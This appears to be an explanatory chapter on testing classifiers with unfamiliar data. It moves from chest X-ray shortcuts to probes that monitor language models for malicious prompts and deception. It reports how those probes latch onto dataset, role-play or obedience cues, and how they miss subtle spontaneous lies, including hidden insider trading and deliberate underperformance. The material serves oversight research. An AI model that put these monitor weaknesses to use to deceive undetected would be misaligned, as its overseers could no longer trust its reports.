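A classifier can do worse at a new hospital while relying on the right feature. The lung-edge network in the earlier example finds 70% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. Suppose the new hospital's labels come from a program that counts a disease as present whenever a report mentions it as a possibility, and a quarter of the positive labels are wrong. The measured detection rate falls to 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 10% = 55%, although the network works as well as before. Mount Sinai's labels in the pneumonia study followed a similarly broad rule. Milder disease or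 a blurrier scanner would also lower the detection rate, but then the network would actually be missing more patients.

A network that relies on a shortcut can keep its score at a new hospital if the shortcut exists there too. If doctors there also put drains in 90% of patients with collapsed lungs and 5% of the others, the drain network keeps its AUC of 0.925. Zech and colleagues warn about this, giving as examples drains and portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too ill to be moved. Testing at ten similar hospitals would add little, because only a site with different practices, such as the emergency department, would expose the problem.

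Comparing groups of patients within one hospital takes less work than testing a transfer between hospitals, but it has limits. Pedersen and colleagues' August 2026 study of the pretrained model MedCLIP compared two brands of scanner, as well as patients with and without drains. The AUC for enlarged hearts was 0.917 on one brand and 0.893 on the other, too small a difference to conclude much from. For collapsed lungs, one brand had only four positive cases in the test set, so the comparison was nearly useless. The drain comparison relied on unreliable labels from a program that marked drains in 46% of the test X-rays without a collapsed lung, which is hard to believe.

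Edits and transfers support each other best when they test the same cue, as with the left and right markers in the COVID-19 study. A team can also estimate how much of the drop in AUC at a new hospital is explained by one cue, by removing that cue from the old test images and comparing the resulting drop with the one at the new hospital.

Editing images works only for cues that someone can name and remove. In the pneumonia study, about 36 of the 49 regions of a typical NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so painting out the metal tokens would have left the shortcut almost intact. Testing the classifier at a hospital with different practices can expose a cue even if nobody knows what it looks like.

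## Classifiers that monitor language models, tested on unfamiliar data

Companies that offer language models often run classifiers alongside them to detect malice in users' requests or deception in the model's answers. Nobody can write a template for malice or for an intent to deceive, and people disagree about which examples count. Developers have only labelled examples to work from, so they need to test these classifiers on collections of text that weren't used in training, much as the classifier in the pneumonia study was tested on data from other hospitals.

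### Leaving out one dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested linear probes that classify prompts as malicious or benign. The probes were trained on the activations that each prompt produces in a language model. The data were about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 public datasets.

Ordinary cross-validation shuffles the datasets together, so a probe trains on some prompts from every dataset that appears in the test. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the analyst sets one whole dataset aside, trains on the others and tests on the missing one, then does the same for each dataset in turn. The AUC fell for all four language models:

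| Language model | Ordinary cross-validation | One dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, a random benign prompt outranked a random malicious one 0.4% of the time in the ordinary test and 8.8% of the time in the harder one. One benign dataset consists of business emails from Enron. A probe trained on some of these emails wrongly flagged 0.8% of new ones, while a probe trained on none of them flagged 17.4%.

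Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. A probe can therefore predict the label of a prompt from these eleven by recognising its dataset, just as the pneumonia network could use the hospital. A separate classifier identified the correct dataset from the activations at least 86% of the time, compared with about 6% expected from guessing.

The drop can also have innocent causes. Datasets differ in the kinds of malicious prompt they contain and in how they define malicious, so a probe may fail on a left-out dataset because it never trained on anything similar. Fomin's results suggest that training on similar data matters. Two of the datasets consist of direct requests for harmful help. The probe detected 71% of these requests when one of the two datasets was left out at a time, but only 45% when both were left out.

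The AUC also pools scores from many separately trained probes, whose scales may differ. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another, so a threshold chosen on familiar data can be badly wrong for other data. But differences in scale don't explain all the errors, because the AUC within a single dataset ranged from 0.994 to 0.655 among the datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

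### Coefficient retention

To look for marks of particular datasets, Fomin trained probes on the units of a sparse autoencoder, so that each weight belonged to something a person could try to name. Let wⱼ be the weight of unit j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and let wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ be its weight in a probe trained without dataset i. The unit's coefficient retention is

rⱼ = minimum over i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

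As an invented example, suppose there are three datasets and a unit has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe:

| Dataset left out | Unit's weight | Ratio to 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| B | 2.2 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The retention is the lowest ratio, 0.03. The unit counts as evidence of malice almost entirely because of dataset C. Perhaps the malicious prompts in C all came from one website with unusual formatting, and the unit responds to that formatting. If the weight had stayed between 1.8 and 2.2, the retention would have been at least 0.9. A negative retention would mean that removing one dataset switches the unit from evidence for malice to evidence against it, or the reverse.

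Fomin found a real unit with a retention of 3%. With a cut-off of 0.5, 14 of the 50 units with the largest weights counted as shortcuts for Llama, and 22 of 50 for Gemma. For Llama, the count falls to 7 at a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 28 at 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so a filter that scored units one at a time could easily have kept them.

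Retention can mislead in both directions. If only one dataset contains malicious prompts in Spanish, a unit that recognises malice in Spanish will lose its weight when that dataset is left out, and look like a shortcut. If two datasets share the same odd formatting, a unit that responds to the formatting may keep its weight when either is left out, and look stable.

Low retention also doesn't show that a unit caused the drop in performance. When Fomin deleted the 14 shortcuts, the average AUC on left-out datasets barely changed, from 0.867 to 0.866, because other units compensated. Standard remedies did little better. The least successful, removing the 16 directions in activation space that best identify the dataset, lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 percentage points. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that identify the dataset seem to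 also carry some of the information about malice.

Fomin warns that a probe that passes this test may still fail against people who try to evade it, because none of the prompts in the datasets were written to evade that probe.

### Honest and deceptive pairs

To train a probe for deception, researchers need activations from the same model when it is deceiving someone and when it is being honest. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues popularised a simple way to get them in 2025. Researchers tell the model to pretend to be an honest person, then give it the beginning of a fact, such as "The blue whale is the". They repeat this with the same words, but tell the model to pretend to be a deceptive person. They record the activations for every word fragment of the full sentence except the last five, so the recording usually stops before the sentence becomes true or false. The probe learns to tell which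 instruction the model received.

A probe can't use the topic or length of the sentence to tell the two cases apart, because they are the same in both. But the instructions differ in more than intent. One contains the word "deceptive" and asks the model to play a character unlike its usual one. Pairs in which the model gives real answers differ in other ways. An honest answer is usually the one the model is more likely to give, and it usually follows the rules the developers trained into the model. A probe could learn to detect any of these differences instead of deception.

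Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes, varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the word fragments, and measured each probe's AUC on more realistic examples of deception. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC. The layer explained 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the word fragments 0.6%. On a second, larger model, the pair explained 71.0%. These shares depend on the alternatives tested. The researchers compared only three layers, for example, and a wider range might have given the layer a larger share.

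Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive, because the instructions set the intent and the facts supply only the content. But the two halves of each pair differ only in the instruction, so the probe must learn from some difference the instruction makes. That difference could equally well be role-play or the tone of the wording.

They also found that no single pair worked well on every dataset. The usual pair had an average AUC of 0.689 over ten datasets but only 0.374 on one of them, where it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The pair that did best on a separate validation set averaged 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but that choice relied on the test labels.

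For a fairer test, the researchers generated new examples of 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and forgery. In 12 of the 16 cases, a probe trained on instructions for the same kind of deception beat the usual probe. The researchers advise companies to decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it.

### Harmless falsehoods

In June 2026 Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tried two of the probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on text that contains falsehoods or deceptive lines but is not meant to fool anyone. One probe had learned from instruction pairs like those above, and the other from role-play in which a character has a reason to lie. In the recital test, for instance, the model plays an actor rehearsing a student's invented excuse. Every example counts as honest, so every flag is a false positive:

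| Harmless text | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a "wrong answers only" game, counterfactual statements, recital | 87% to 100% |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing a lie, translating a lie | Below 36% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant, instruction-pair probe | 4% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant, role-play probe | 96% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to false statements, role-play or the subject of deception. False statements can't be the whole explanation, because the probes flagged translated lies much less often than recited ones, though both are false. As deployed, the probes would flag many jokes, but the rates describe only one threshold for each probe. Real lies might score higher than sarcasm, in which case a higher threshold would help.

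von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, published a larger test in September. They gave three language models 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and an astronomer who believes that the Sun circles the Earth. They collected 8,916 answers, half of them false answers given in character and half true answers from the model's usual assistant role. Most of the eight earlier probes they tried separated the two groups well, with an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94.

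But the instructions alone also separated these groups, since only the false answers followed an instruction to play a character. The researchers therefore placed the true and false answers after the same instruction. In a further test, the true answer broke a formatting rule and the false one obeyed it. For instance, the model had to add two numbers and give the result in square brackets, and the correct sum appeared in round ones. These are the results for four of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

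| Training data of the probe | Different instructions | Same instruction | True answer breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |

An AUC of 0.032 means the probe almost always scored the obedient falsehood as more truthful than the disobedient truth. Truth and obedience had presumably occurred together in its training data, and the probe had learned to rely heavily on obedience.

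The two studies use different definitions of a lie. When a model playing a medieval character states the character's false belief, Gupta and colleagues label the statement honest because nobody intends to deceive. Von Klinski and colleagues label it a lie because it contradicts what the model would say in its usual role and could misinform a user. Flagging the statement is a false positive in the first study and a correct detection in the second, so no probe can do well on such statements by both standards. A company has to choose a definition before it can measure an error rate.

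The labels can be wrong even with a definition. Gupta and colleagues examined DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios for testing whether models deceive. In 27 of them, at least one version of the prompt left out the information the model was supposed to be hiding. A model that answered such a prompt in good faith could receive the label "deceptive".

### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Most training examples of deception come from models told to deceive, but a company mainly wants to catch deception that nobody asked for. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, July 2026) compares instructed and uninstructed deception. Its detector is a linear probe that picks out answers for closer review during a model's training. In the test scenarios, the model has information that someone might want to hide, and a user asks a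 question related to it.

Over all the deceptive answers, the detector's AUC was 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter one. But more than 90% of those answers came from models instructed to deceive. The researchers compared each deceptive answer with a truthful answer to the same scenario and counted how often the deceptive one scored higher. It did so in 90% to 100% of pairs for instructed deception, depending on the model and the training data, but in only 53% to 72% for spontaneous deception, where chance is 50%. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's. The overall AUC did not show this weakness, just as the overall AUC for collapsed lungs did not show the weaker performance on patients without drains.

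Hollinsworth and colleagues are reluctant to attribute the misses to the detector alone, because the spontaneous lies were subtle. Many relied on omission or euphemism, and in several the damaging fact was almost as plain as in the truthful answer. In one example about unsafe shipments, the model admitted the security failure in nearly the same words in both answers, and their scores differed by less than 0.01. Some of the misses may therefore be due to incorrect labels.

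*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, September 2026) reports a more hopeful result. Luikham wrote scenarios that gave a 70-billion-parameter model a reason to deceive without telling it to. A probe trained on instructed deception reached a balanced accuracy of 89.3% on this spontaneous deception. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of deceptive answers that the probe flags and the share of honest answers that it doesn't. A probe trained on spontaneous deception reached 93.4% on spontaneous deception and 98.0% on instructed deception, compared with 100% on instructed deception for a probe trained on it.

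The lies in Luikham's study were probably easier to recognise than those in the July study. It seems unlikely that the probes instead recognised the scenarios that invite lies, because a probe that read the model's activations just before the answer began reached only 53.0% on spontaneous deception. The 89.3% is also the best result from several ways of training and applying the probe. When Luikham trained probes on instructed deception to distinguish invention from omission, they correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous inventions and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

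Detectors can also raise far more false alarms on unfamiliar data. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the detection threshold to catch 90% of lies. They measured false-positive rates below 3% for all but the smallest models when the training and test data were of the same kind. When they trained the detector on a different dataset, the rate for the Qwen models rose above 30%.

### Better training data and fewer directions

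To try to fix the failures under role-play, von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, and on questions that came with an instruction to give the wrong answer. The training data include both the right and the wrong answer to each question, labelled true or false. In these examples the true answer disobeys the instruction and is less likely than the false one, so a probe that relied on obedience or likelihood would misclassify them.

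On Llama, the new probe's AUC was 0.980 with different instructions and 0.976 with the same instruction. It also scored 1.000 on the formatting test, which is less impressive because the researchers had designed the training data with obedience in mind. Other false cues probably remain. On a newer model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the formatting test and two similar ones, but its AUC was only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same instruction. The new probe also detects falsehood, not intent, so it would probably flag sarcasm.

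Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, left the training data unchanged but restricted which activation directions the probe could use. They found the 100 directions along which activations varied most in a set of role-play examples. For each direction, a language model read the examples at the two extremes, described how they differed, and rated from 1 to 10 how well that difference should carry over to other settings. Yoo and Skapars then trained a probe on only the 19 directions that got the highest rating in two separate runs. This resembles the older method of choosing features before training, except that a language model chooses them.

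| AUC on unfamiliar data | All activations | 19 chosen directions | Directions chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding insider trading in a report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The last column shows that the training examples contained enough information for a much better probe in both cases. Without labels from the new setting, the method found most of the useful directions for insider trading but few for the deliberate failures. The study covers one language model and one training set, so it doesn't show how often the method would help.

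In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained more complex probes on 163,016 varied transcripts. They reported strong results on unfamiliar tests, including when they set thresholds for a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Refusal rates in use

The AI company Anthropic runs classifiers that block requests for dangerous help. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an early version would add refusals on 0.38% of the company's traffic, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a later version. These figures come from real user requests rather than test sets, so unfamiliar data would make them inaccurate only if the traffic changed.

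Nobody labels all of that traffic, but the refusal rate still limits the false-positive rate if harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 in a million requests are harmful. With a refusal rate of 0.05%, the classifier refuses 500 requests. If it catches all 100 harmful ones, the other 400 refusals are mistakes, a false-positive rate of 0.04%. If it catches none, all 500 refusals are mistakes, and the rate is 0.05%.

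The false-positive rate is therefore almost the same in both cases, while the detection rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% also leaves the detection rate unknown. If the traffic was similar, nearly all of the refusals that disappeared must have been false positives, but the later version could be catching more or fewer of the 100 harmful requests than the earlier one.

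To measure how many harmful requests a classifier misses, a company needs requests it already knows to be harmful. Anthropic has had people spend thousands of hours trying to defeat its classifiers. This testing can reveal weaknesses, but it doesn't measure the detection rate for real misuse, because the testers' requests are not a random sample of the harmful requests in real traffic.
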